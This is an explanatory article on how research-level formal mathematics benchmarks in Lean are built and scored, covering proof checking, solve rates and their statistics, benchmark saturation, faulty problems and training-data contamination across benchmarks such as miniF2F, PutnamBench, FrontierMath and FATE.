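# Research-level formal mathematics benchmarks: how they are built, and the problems of contamination and difficulty calibration

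## Formal statements, machine-checked proofs and how a benchmark scores them

A formal mathematics benchmark measures how well AI systems prove theorems. It is a set of mathematical statements written as code for a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in a precise language. The system under test receives a statement and returns a proof, which the proof assistant accepts or rejects. The score is the share of statements with an accepted proof. Early benchmarks took their statements from school competitions and university examinations. AI systems now solve nearly all of those, so newer benchmarks use open conjectures, which are precise statements that nobody has proved or disproved, and theorems from research papers. Scores on the newer benchmarks are harder to interpret because the proof of a published theorem may be in a model's training data, and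 nobody knows in advance how hard an unsolved problem is.

### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Most of these benchmarks use Lean 4, a proof assistant and programming language. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as an object of that type. It checks a proof by checking that the object has the stated type. Instead of writing the object by hand, people usually write tactics, which are short commands for steps such as simplifying an expression or starting an induction, and Lean builds the object from them.

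The kernel is the core of Lean that checks whether a finished proof is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on Lean's internals, defines it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, an accidental bug in a tactic, or a mistake by the AI model that chose the tactic, does not let a false theorem through. Trust in the proof therefore depends on a fairly small program. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists several other checkers that also accept the whole of Lean's main library.

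That library is Mathlib, a shared collection of formalized definitions and theorems. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page counts 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems. Benchmarks depend heavily on Mathlib because, without it, a statement about schemes (the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry) would first have to define schemes from scratch. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, includes an exercise on when a scheme is "integral". With Mathlib's definitions, the statement takes about three lines of Lean and the accepted proof takes more than eighty.

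### Statements without proofs

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so anyone can write a statement without having a proof. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* page, which describes a large collection of such statements, gives the one-line example that e + π is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. Nobody has proved this, but Lean accepts the statement as well formed.

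When a statement has no proof yet, Lean still needs something in the proof's place, and the word `sorry` fills it. A file containing `sorry` compiles with a warning. `sorry` relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which according to Lean's documentation can prove anything, so a proof that depends on it is worthless. This dependence is easy to detect with a command, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through earlier results. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms: one makes mutually implying statements equal, one allows a choice of an element from any nonempty type, and one governs the construction of quotients. The usual task for an AI system is to replace `sorry` with a proof that the kernel accepts and that uses no axioms beyond these.

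### A worked example: the Erdős–Straus conjecture

In 1948 Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that 4/n is always a sum of three fractions with numerator 1. In the version with distinct fractions, for every whole number n > 2 there are conjectured to be whole numbers 1 ≤ x < y < z such that 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. Barbeau's *The 4/n Problem* gives the example 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/10, and Pomerance's *The Erdős–Straus Conjecture* (2026) gives 4/17 = 1/6 + 1/17 + 1/102.

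Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 242* page states the conjecture as a Lean theorem. Written out with its missing proof, it amounts to this:

```
theorem erdos_242 (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
      (4 : ℚ) / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z := by
  sorry
```

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem erdos_242` | starts a theorem and gives it a name |
| `(n : ℕ)` | let n be any natural number (0, 1, 2, and so on) |
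| `(hn : 2 < n)` | assume that n is greater than 2, and label this assumption `hn` |
| `:` at the end of the first line | the claim begins here |
| `∃ x y z : ℕ,` | there exist natural numbers x, y and z such that |
| `∧` | and |
| `1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z` | x is at least 1, y is larger than x, and z is larger than y |
| `(4 : ℚ) / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z` | the equation, with 4 as a rational number |
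| `:= by` | the proof begins here |
| `sorry` | no proof yet |

The assumption `2 < n` is necessary because three distinct unit fractions add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, which is less than 4/2. The condition `1 ≤ x` excludes zero, since Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The marking `(4 : ℚ)` makes Lean evaluate the whole equation in the rational numbers. Without it, Lean would divide natural numbers and drop the remainder, so 4/5 would equal 0 and the theorem would become trivial.

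A single case shows what a completed proof looks like:

```
example : ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
    (4 : ℚ) / 5 = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z :=
  ⟨2, 5, 10, by norm_num⟩
```

The angle brackets supply the three numbers, and `norm_num`, a tactic for arithmetic with explicit numbers, proves the inequalities and the equation. A proof of the full theorem would have to produce x, y and z for every n, or show indirectly that they exist.

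Nobody has found one. The conjecture is number 242 on erdosproblems.com, a catalogue of Erdős's problems run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists it among 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and none of the five AI models tested proved or disproved it. Weisstein, in *Erdős-Straus Conjecture*, reports computer verification up to 10^18 and a result dated 10 November 2026 that limits how many exceptions there can be below a given size but doesn't rule them all out. Pomerance explains that, for the version that allows equal fractions, it is enough to consider prime n, and simple identities settle every prime except those that leave a remainder of 1, 121, 169, 289, 361 or 529 when divided by 840. A benchmark gives no credit for this strong evidence or for narrowing down the remaining cases, because the kernel accepts a proof of the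 conjecture only if it covers every n.

### Other ways of grading

The same conjecture shows why benchmark builders use Lean despite the extra work. Many mathematics benchmarks compare a final answer, usually a number, with a stored one. This is easy to do, but a right answer can come from a wrong argument. For Erdős–Straus, the final answer would be "true" or "false", so a guess would have a fair chance of being right.

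Some benchmarks of open problems work around this by asking for an object that is hard to find and easy to check, such as a graph with a particular property. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and have no such object. Even where the format fits, it often works in one direction only. A counterexample to Erdős–Straus would be a single number n, and a finite search could confirm that no x, y and z exist for it. If the conjecture is true, there is no number to hand in. A Lean benchmark can accept a proof of the statement or a proof of its negation, so either outcome is solvable in principle. (The exception is a statement that Lean's axioms leave undecided.)

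Human referees can judge any argument that a person can read. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. They also assessed novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it, none of which Lean can do. But referees disagree, and each new system requires the same amount of expert labour again, whereas a Lean check costs little and gives the same result each time.

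Formal checking limits a benchmark to problems that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because the argument uses a standard result that Mathlib lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom think their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. The kernel checks a proof only against the statement as written, which may differ from what the mathematician meant.

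### Three different tasks

"Doing formal mathematics" can mean any of three tasks, and a score in one is weak evidence about the others.

Proof discovery means finding a proof that nobody has yet. Proving the Erdős–Straus conjecture is an example, and the system has to supply both the mathematical idea and the Lean code.

Proof formalization means translating a theorem's known informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical language, into one that the kernel accepts. When a machine does the translating, it is usually called autoformalization. The translation can take a lot of work even for textbook material. One ProofBench problem concerns how the dimension of a geometric object drops when a hypersurface cuts it. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, built about 450 lines of supporting theory before it reached the problem's statement.

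Statement formalization means translating a problem into Lean without a proof. Benchmark builders do most of this work, increasingly with the help of AI. Lean's kernel can check that a statement is well-formed, but not whether it says what the mathematician intended.

In practice, discovery and formalization are hard to tell apart. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection containing the Erdős–Straus statement, labels 1,642 statements as open research problems and 2,923 as solved, and assigns the solved ones to autoformalization. But its baseline tests do not necessarily give the system the known proof, so a model may recall the published argument from training or work out its own, and an accepted proof does not show which happened.

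### The systems under test

The simplest system is a language model that receives the statement and writes a complete Lean proof in one attempt, without being able to compile it first. One misremembered lemma name is enough to make the proof fail, even if the argument is otherwise sound.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It writes a partial proof, runs Lean, reads the error messages, searches Mathlib for a lemma and tries again. ProofBench allows 40 such turns and one final submission. Vals AI found that nearly all the proofs the model DeepSeek V4 submitted were correct, but it scored only 16% because it usually ran out of turns without submitting.

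Tree search builds a proof one step at a time. At each step, Lean can display the goals that remain. A neural network proposes tactics, each of which leads to a new set of goals, and the program explores the resulting branches, spending most effort on those the network rates as promising. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way.

*Formal Conjectures* compares all of these on 100 statements drawn at random from those in the collection that are not open problems. Half are research theorems, and the rest are textbook results and supporting statements, many of them routine checks on definitions.

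| System | Single answer | Agent with Lean tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |

Access to Lean makes far more difference here than the choice of model. AlphaProof solved 43.1% of the problems with 1,000 search simulations per problem and 48.7% with 16,000, so sixteen times the computation raised its score by less than six percentage points. AlphaProof Nexus, a hybrid that runs the model Gemini 3.1 Pro in an agent loop and can pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, solved 66.0%, compared with 22.2% for Gemini answering once.

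### Solve rate, pass@k and standard error

All of these percentages are solve rates. A solve rate is the share of a benchmark's problems that a system solves under stated conditions, including the tools, the budget and the number of attempts.

AI systems usually behave somewhat randomly, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. Pass@k is the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k attempts. If a system has probability q of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.2 and k = 5, this is about 67%. Two systems can therefore have the same pass@1 but very different pass@5. For example, a system that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures, while one with an even chance on every problem rises from 50% to about 97%.

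In tests by Adamczewski and Bloom, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%) with one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 each. After further attempts, some with larger budgets, it had resolved 5 (7%) at least once. It resolved one of the additions, the Erdős–Sós conjecture in graph theory, in one of three attempts. The 7% is not a proper pass@k, because the budgets and the number of attempts varied, and Adamczewski and Bloom do not present it as a benchmark score.

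A solve rate is also statistically uncertain, because a benchmark contains only some of the problems its builders could have chosen. For one attempt at each of n problems, with a solve rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Claude Opus 5 with tools has a solve rate of 68% on 100 problems, so the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/100), or about 0.047, and a rough 95% range is two standard errors either way, from 59% to 77%. GPT 5.6 Luna's 62% lies inside that range. Since both models attempted the same problems, a closer comparison would look at those that only one of them solved, but a six-point difference on a set of this size is weak evidence that one model is better.

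*Formal Conjectures* reports a much smaller spread over ten repeated runs, between 0.9 and 2.1 points. This spread measures how much a score varies when the same system tries the same 100 problems again. It doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of those 100 problems.

The formula assumes that the problems are a random sample, which is true of this set but not of the 68 Erdős conjectures, because Bloom chose them by hand. It also fails for scores of 0% and 100%, where it gives a standard error of zero. Four of the five models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested resolved none of the 68. Even if the conjectures had been a random sample, that result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true solve rate of up to about 4%.

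## Saturation of competition and exam benchmarks

A benchmark cannot reliably separate the leading systems when they all score near 100%, just as it cannot when they all score near zero. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores approach its maximum and the differences between them lie within statistical error. They call it stagnant when the top systems are tied well below the maximum. The set of 68 Erdős conjectures, of which the tested models resolved almost none, is an example of a stagnant benchmark. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again once better systems appear, but a saturated one cannot separate the top systems until someone changes its problems.

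### 97% against 99% on miniF2F

miniF2F consists of 488 formal statements from high-school competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Half are for use during development, and the other 244 are the test. Suppose that one system proves 97% of the test problems and another proves 99%. The standard error of the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ on n problems is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). Here that is √((0.97 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.01)/244), or about 1.3 percentage points. A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, about 2.5 points, to be significant at the 95% level, so a two-point lead is not enough.

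Comparing the systems only on problems that exactly one of them solved leads to the same conclusion. The scores correspond to about 237 and 242 problems out of 244. The evidence for the stronger system is strongest if it solved everything the weaker one did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those five problems, and the probability that the same system solved all five would be 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With six problems the probability falls to 3.1%, so a lead must be at least six problems to be statistically significant on a test of any size. On miniF2F, a perfect score is therefore not significantly different from 239 out of 244, or 98%.

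As scores approach 100%, random error shrinks, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. At a score of 50% on miniF2F, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the remaining 50 points span nearly sixteen standard errors. At 99%, the standard error is 0.6 points, and the one remaining point spans about one and a half. A system that could prove far harder theorems would get almost the same score as one that could barely prove those in miniF2F.

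Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. Benchmark age and test size were the most consistent predictors, with larger tests saturating later. The researchers found no benefit from keeping test problems private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private problems, too few to settle the question.

### Faulty problems lower the ceiling

A false statement has no proof, so if five of miniF2F's 244 test statements were false, the highest possible score would be 98%, and the best systems would appear to be stuck just below 100%. A faulty statement can also raise scores by being too easy to prove, as the Erdős–Straus conjecture would be without the annotation that marks its fractions as rational numbers.

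miniF2F's original release had errors of this kind. Research groups made their own corrected subsets, which, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), made their results difficult to compare. Ospanov (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, measured how much the faults mattered for systems that read a problem in ordinary language, write the Lean statement themselves and then prove it. A system got credit only if its formal proof corresponded to the original problem. The best combination of translator and prover reached 40% on the original miniF2F and 70% on a corrected version, so much of the apparent failure came from the benchmark.

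Tests that compare final answers have a similar weakness, because a correct solution fails if the stored answer is wrong. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the best-documented case. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, so 42% had contained errors. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier case from January 2026, in which a grading fault had marked five model configurations wrong on a problem they had answered correctly. Another problem was misstated, and two configurations solved it once Epoch AI had fixed the wording.

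Faulty problems matter more as systems improve. If three problems in a hundred are impossible to get right, a system that scores 60% fails on 37 sound problems and three faulty ones. A system that scores 97% fails only on the faulty ones, so its three missing points don't reflect its ability.

### miniF2F and PutnamBench

When miniF2F appeared in 2021, the best prover solved 29.2% of the test problems, according to *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026). Four years later the record was 99.6%, or 243 of the 244 problems. Some intermediate scores depended on very large numbers of attempts. The largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for instance, reached 88.9% in 2025 with 8,192 attempts per problem.

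*PutnamBench* took its problems from the Putnam competition, a North American undergraduate contest in which the median score is typically zero out of 120. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote the statements by hand, including 672 in Lean. Together, all the methods they tried at launch proved less than 1% of the problems. GPT-4o solved one problem in Lean when given ten attempts at each.

About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer, such as a formula, and a proof that it is correct. Older benchmarks included the answer in the theorem statement, which can remove the hardest part of the problem. PutnamBench keeps the answer separate from the theorem statement, so an evaluator can supply it or require the system to find it. A score with the answers supplied is therefore a weaker result than the same score without them.

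By January 2026, scores on the PutnamBench leaderboard were much higher. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 at 581 problems (86%) and Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover at 668 (99%). Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page reports all 672 solved as of 25 August 2026, at an average cost of about $74 per problem and a maximum of $1,469. Manrique and colleagues count four systems with reported scores of 672. The best reported score thus rose from under 1% to 100% in about two years.

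The cost of a proof can still distinguish systems when their scores no longer do. In January, Aleph solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with a limit of $400, and 668, four short of a perfect score, with a limit of $1,400.

Yu and colleagues published FormalMATH, a Lean benchmark, in 2025. *Formal Conjectures* notes that solutions to FormalMATH problems appear online, as they do for the earlier benchmarks miniF2F and PutnamBench, and that this makes it difficult to distinguish reasoning from memorization.

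### FrontierMath

Saturation has also reached much harder final-answer tests. FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and Tier 4 contains research-level ones. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model on Tier 4 in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3%. That is three of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro later solved six, or eight when two runs were combined, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on Tiers 1 to 3.

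OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* gives a Tier 4 score of 98%. The corrected tier has 41 private problems, so this corresponds to 40 correct answers (97.6%). Manrique and colleagues report that FrontierMath's maintainers now consider the tier saturated. Because the tier is so small, a system with 35 correct answers (85%) would be statistically tied with GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the last rise comes from the corrections. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of Tier 4's original 50 problems. If no model could have solved any of those, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 60% of the sound problems. Faulty problems may also have distorted earlier estimates of what models could do. An October 2025 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page said that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once and that less than 70% were within reach. Seven months later,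 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, so some that seemed out of reach may have been faulty.

### Benchmarks in Leipzig

New benchmarks can saturate quickly too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions between 1 April and 15 May 2026, most of them at a three-day workshop. Each question had to build on publicly accessible research and have a unique answer that was hard to guess, such as a number or a polynomial. After a contributor entered a question and its answer, five leading models attempted it, and the organisers accepted it only if at most three were right. Contributors also had to write a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake in their own answer.

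| Stage | Date in 2026 | Models and attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Never solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 May | Five models and their predecessors, one attempt each | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | 22 May | Three models, 20 attempts each | 75 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 June | Two models with extended reasoning, three attempts each | 88 | 2 |
| 4 | 28 September | Nine configurations of newer models, one attempt each | 91 | 1 |

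The fall from 41 unsolved questions to one has several causes. Scores in stage 1 were low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that four or five of the same models could answer. Those models also had no web search or code execution, while most of the later ones had both. Repeated attempts helped too. Weaker models, with 20 attempts in stage 2, had already solved two of the four questions that no model solved in stage 4.

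Corrections also changed the totals. After an AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical errors, contributors revised 12 questions and the organisers removed three. Contributors later changed four more answers, three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's. Disagreement with a strong model is a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, but this check would not catch mistakes that the model shares.

In stage 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. GPT-6 Astra solved ten that Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved four that GPT-6 Astra did not. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. By the same test, no two of the six best configurations differ significantly, but GPT-6 Astra does differ significantly from Claude Opus 5, which solved 75. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercise-style questions based on public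 research have reached their limits for the best models.

### What a ceiling score can mean

A perfect score on a formal benchmark shows that the system proved every statement, but not how it found the proofs. There are three main explanations.

One possible explanation for scores near a benchmark's ceiling is ability. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a benchmark validly measures a task, such scores may mean that systems have mastered it. Success on new problems supports this reading. *Formal Conjectures* reports that Seed-Prover and Aristotle reached the equivalent of a gold medal at the 2025 IMO, whose problems were new that year.

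Another explanation is leakage. A model that has memorized an informal solution only has to translate it into Lean. This can happen even if, as Tsoukalas and colleagues argued in 2024, direct contamination of PutnamBench was impossible because nobody had written formal proofs of its problems. The Leipzig questions have been public since June 2026, without their answers, and every model in stage 4 came out after that. Stump and colleagues expect later models to score higher for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, as the papers behind the questions enter training data. They therefore treat the dated series of results, rather than any single score, as their finding.

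A system may also have been trained for the format. Competition problems are short, self-contained and limited to a familiar range of topics, and practice on thousands of similar statements may not carry over to other mathematics. One version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved over 75% of miniF2F but only 10.3% of the research theorems in Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak (2025), *RLMEval*, even with informal proofs. The research theorems were harder, so training for the format probably explains only part of the gap.

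One way to test for memorization is to alter the problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) introduces 488 variants of the miniF2F test statements, with changes to the numbers, the variables and the statements themselves. A system that had memorized particular proofs should do worse on the variants, but one trained heavily on competition problems in general might do just as well, because the variants keep the same style.

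### Why a final answer leaves the proof untested

FrontierMath and the Leipzig questions are also limited because, unlike miniF2F and PutnamBench, they score only the final answer. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a correct answer earns one point. The instructions ask for an explanation, but it doesn't affect the score, so a correct guess earns as much as a proof.

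A problem from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, shows how much easier it can be to compute an answer than to prove it. The problem asks for the number of triples of positive integers a, b, c, none greater than 3^6, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3^7. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* notes that this is easy with a Python script and much harder without one. The script finds the number by trying the possibilities, but a proof has to explain why the count is right, which requires an argument about remainders of cubes.

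Access to code made a large difference in Leipzig too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one, although the second run also used a higher effort setting. Guessing was also a concern because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

In 2025, models scored much higher on problems that ask only for an answer than on problems that require a proof. Grok 4 scored 88% on a group of answer-only high-school competitions, but 12% on the 2025 IMO, where human graders marked full proofs. Many of its initial IMO responses gave little more than a final answer, and it scored 21% with a prompt that encouraged longer solutions. The IMO problems were also harder, so the gap doesn't reflect proof-writing alone.

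Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) caution in *From Solvers to Research* that better scores on exact-answer tests do not by themselves demonstrate an ability to write formal proofs. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this warning. It scored 98% on Tier 4, while a pre-release version resolved only 3% of the Erdős conjectures. Unlike Tier 4 problems, those conjectures are unsolved and require a Lean proof, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

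### A benchmark without a maximum

Manrique and colleagues designed SqueezeBench so that each success makes the benchmark harder. Its ten problems concern functions whose exact values mathematicians know only in limited cases. One function gives the length of the shortest Golomb ruler with a given number of marks. On a Golomb ruler, no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. With four marks the shortest length is 6, for example with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. For 28 marks, the benchmark's proved lower and upper bounds are 536 and 585.

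To replace a bound, a system must supply a new function and prove in Lean that it is valid, never worse than the old one and better in at least one case. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 improved all 20 of the initial bounds, and agents based on two newer models then improved 19 of them again. This design has no maximum score, but it can still stagnate if nobody improves the bounds. It also gives no single number for ranking systems. None of the bounds from the Opus 5 run went beyond the published literature, so agents could succeed in that run by formalizing known mathematics as well as by discovering new results.

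## Formalizing known research results as a test

Competition problems are short and need little theory. For harder material, benchmark builders have turned to graduate textbooks, research papers and the projects in which mathematicians write long proofs in Lean. Mathematicians have already proved nearly all of these results, so the main difficulty is to express known mathematics in a form that the kernel accepts. The difficulty depends largely on how much of the supporting theory the system has to build itself.

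### Isolated theorems

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) contains three sets of algebra problems of increasing difficulty. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate course exams, and FATE-X has 100 at or beyond the level of PhD qualifying exams. The two harder sets draw on textbooks, exams, research papers and the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. Each file contains the problem in ordinary language, its Lean statement and a single `sorry`. In 38 of the FATE-X problems, the statement uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. The file defines these concepts, but the system has to prove even their basic properties before it can use them.

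To check the difficulty levels, Jiang and colleagues gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra five problems each, stated in ordinary language, and two and a half hours to solve them. The participants solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems. Half an hour per problem is not much for FATE-X, so the 21% is better evidence of the gap between the two sets than of what an algebraist could do with a week.

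In 2025 the best models proved 3% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X, with 64 attempts per problem. Experts who read the models' informal reasoning found it correct noticeably more often than the Lean code that followed. The most common problems with the code were references to Mathlib lemmas that don't exist and a poor command of Lean. In July 2026, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reported 87% on FATE-H and 34% on FATE-X for a small open model. By October, *h1* (2026) reported 90% on FATE-X for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol. The same setup proved 14 of the 23 graduate-level theorems in FormalQualBench and 78 of 100 solved problems from Formal Conjectures.

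Scores on FATE-X thus rose from 0% to 90% in eleven months, but the test conditions changed as well as the models. The 2025 models wrote each proof without compiling it, while the later agents could revise theirs hundreds of times. In one of the *h1* runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash worked on one FATE-X problem for 95 hours before the checker accepted its proof on the 546th iteration. Since the models' informal reasoning was already better than their Lean code in 2025, much of the rise is probably due to improvement in writing Lean rather than in algebra.

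ProofBench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, covers more fields, including probability, logic and algebraic geometry. Lean experts chose 100 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams and formalized them, and the company keeps them private. Each system receives the statement in ordinary language and in Lean, but no proof. As of 29 October 2026, Vals AI lists four systems at 100%: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver. Another four have 99%. The top nine systems are statistically tied, because a lead of fewer than six problems is not significant, and ProofBench is saturated. Sonnet 5.5 cost an average of $0.56 per problem, compared with $9.35 for AlephProver.

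With a limit of $75 per problem, AlephProver proved 99 problems and failed only on the one about cutting a geometric object with a hypersurface, for which Aristotle had built 450 lines of theory. With a higher limit, it proved that one too, at a cost of $113. AlephProver and Aristotle return a whole file and can state separate lemmas, whereas the language models have to fit every intermediate result into one proof, which makes problems that need a lot of supporting theory more awkward for them.

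### LeanEval

LeanEval, from the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, consists largely of famous theorems. An earlier version of the catalogue, Lean's *Problems*, has 112 main problems, including Fermat's Last Theorem, the Poincaré conjecture and the Jordan curve theorem, along with a few much easier ones. According to the introduction on Lean's website, problems should be hard but usually not open, should preferably have a public informal proof, and should need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. The organisers typically dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it in a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

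Anyone can submit a solution, and a program called Comparator checks that the solution proves exactly the given statement and uses only permitted axioms. Some problems require the solver to supply definitions as well as proofs. In one, the solver has to construct the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object with a group structure that encodes information about the curve, and then prove properties that determine it. An arbitrary definition that compiles would therefore fail.

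The benchmark's code repository dates from 10 April 2026, and the organisers hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of the problems at launch. Lean's leaderboard for submitted solutions lists 264 problems solved by Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math. In less than eight months, this one system solved more than twice as many problems as the earlier catalogue contained. Its solutions include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a theorem of Wang and Zahl that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction has dimension three. The count of 264 does not give a solve rate because the catalogue kept growing.

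The leaderboard also doesn't reliably show what a system can do alone, since it sets no common budget and allows human help. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes an accepted solution to one of LeanEval's software-verification tasks. The solution has about 28,600 lines in 233 files, and a human operator gave strategic guidance.

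A LeanEval problem can become easier without any change to its statement. The rules in Lean's repository now allow solutions to import outside libraries, including one on the classification of finite simple groups. The known proof of Schreier's conjecture, a LeanEval problem about the symmetries of these groups, relies on that classification, so a solver who can import it has far less to prove than one who starts from Mathlib.

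### Work inside real projects

A large Lean project contains hundreds of its own definitions and lemmas, which a system has to understand before it can contribute. RLMEval tests this ability with 613 theorems from six projects, including formalizations of Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and parts of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each project has a blueprint, a document that sets out the argument in ordinary language and links its main steps to the Lean code. RLMEval uses only those main steps, whose human-written proofs average 16.6 lines, compared with 6.6 for the projects' auxiliary lemmas.

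The system gets everything that comes before the theorem in the same file. Poiroux and colleagues varied whether it also got the project's auxiliary lemmas and whether it got the informal proof. The table shows how many theorems the best model, a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved with 128 attempts per theorem.

| | Without auxiliary lemmas | With auxiliary lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Without the informal proof | 8.8% | 14.7% |
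| With the informal proof | 10.3% | 16.7% |

Providing the auxiliary lemmas in Lean added about six points, while providing the informal proof added no more than two. Some of the informal proofs were too terse to help much, and the lemmas also show how the human authors divided up the argument. These results date from 2025 and come from models with about 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

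*SorryDB* takes its tasks from the `sorry` placeholders that mathematicians leave for unfinished proofs in large Lean projects and return to later. Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected 5,663 of these placeholders from 78 public repositories and tested systems on 1,000 recent ones. A task may be a whole theorem or one step in a partly written proof. The system works with the project's own code, and a solution counts if the project compiles and the `sorry` is gone.

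An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash did best, solving 30.3%. Feedback from Lean helped more than repeated guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 15.4% with 32 independent attempts, but 27.1% with at most 16 attempts when it could read the error messages. Lean's built-in automation solved 8.4% without any AI model, more than the 7.8% Claude Opus 4.5 solved with one attempt. All the approaches together solved 35.7%.

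One task from a project on Brownian motion required a proof that if a function is continuous from the right and has limits from the left, then the square of its norm has both properties. The agent with a search tool kept looking for a suitable library lemma and failed. The same model without the tool solved the task by reading the project's definition and proving its two conditions one by one.

Nobody knows the highest possible score on SorryDB, because some of the statements with unfinished proofs may be false. The checker also rejected solutions that added new lemmas or imports, which ruled out some ordinary ways to finish a proof. A low score may therefore reflect these restrictions as well as the difficulty of the mathematics.

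Mistral AI's FLTEval tests whole contributions to a project rather than single gaps. Its tasks come from pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) in the public project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The system has to complete all the proofs in a pull request and correctly define any new concepts. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 solved 28.9% with one attempt and 43.2% with eight, compared with 39.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 at about seven times the cost. The same Leanstral model solved 87% of FATE-H and every problem in miniF2F, so it did much better on isolated theorems than on project work.

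### AutoformBench

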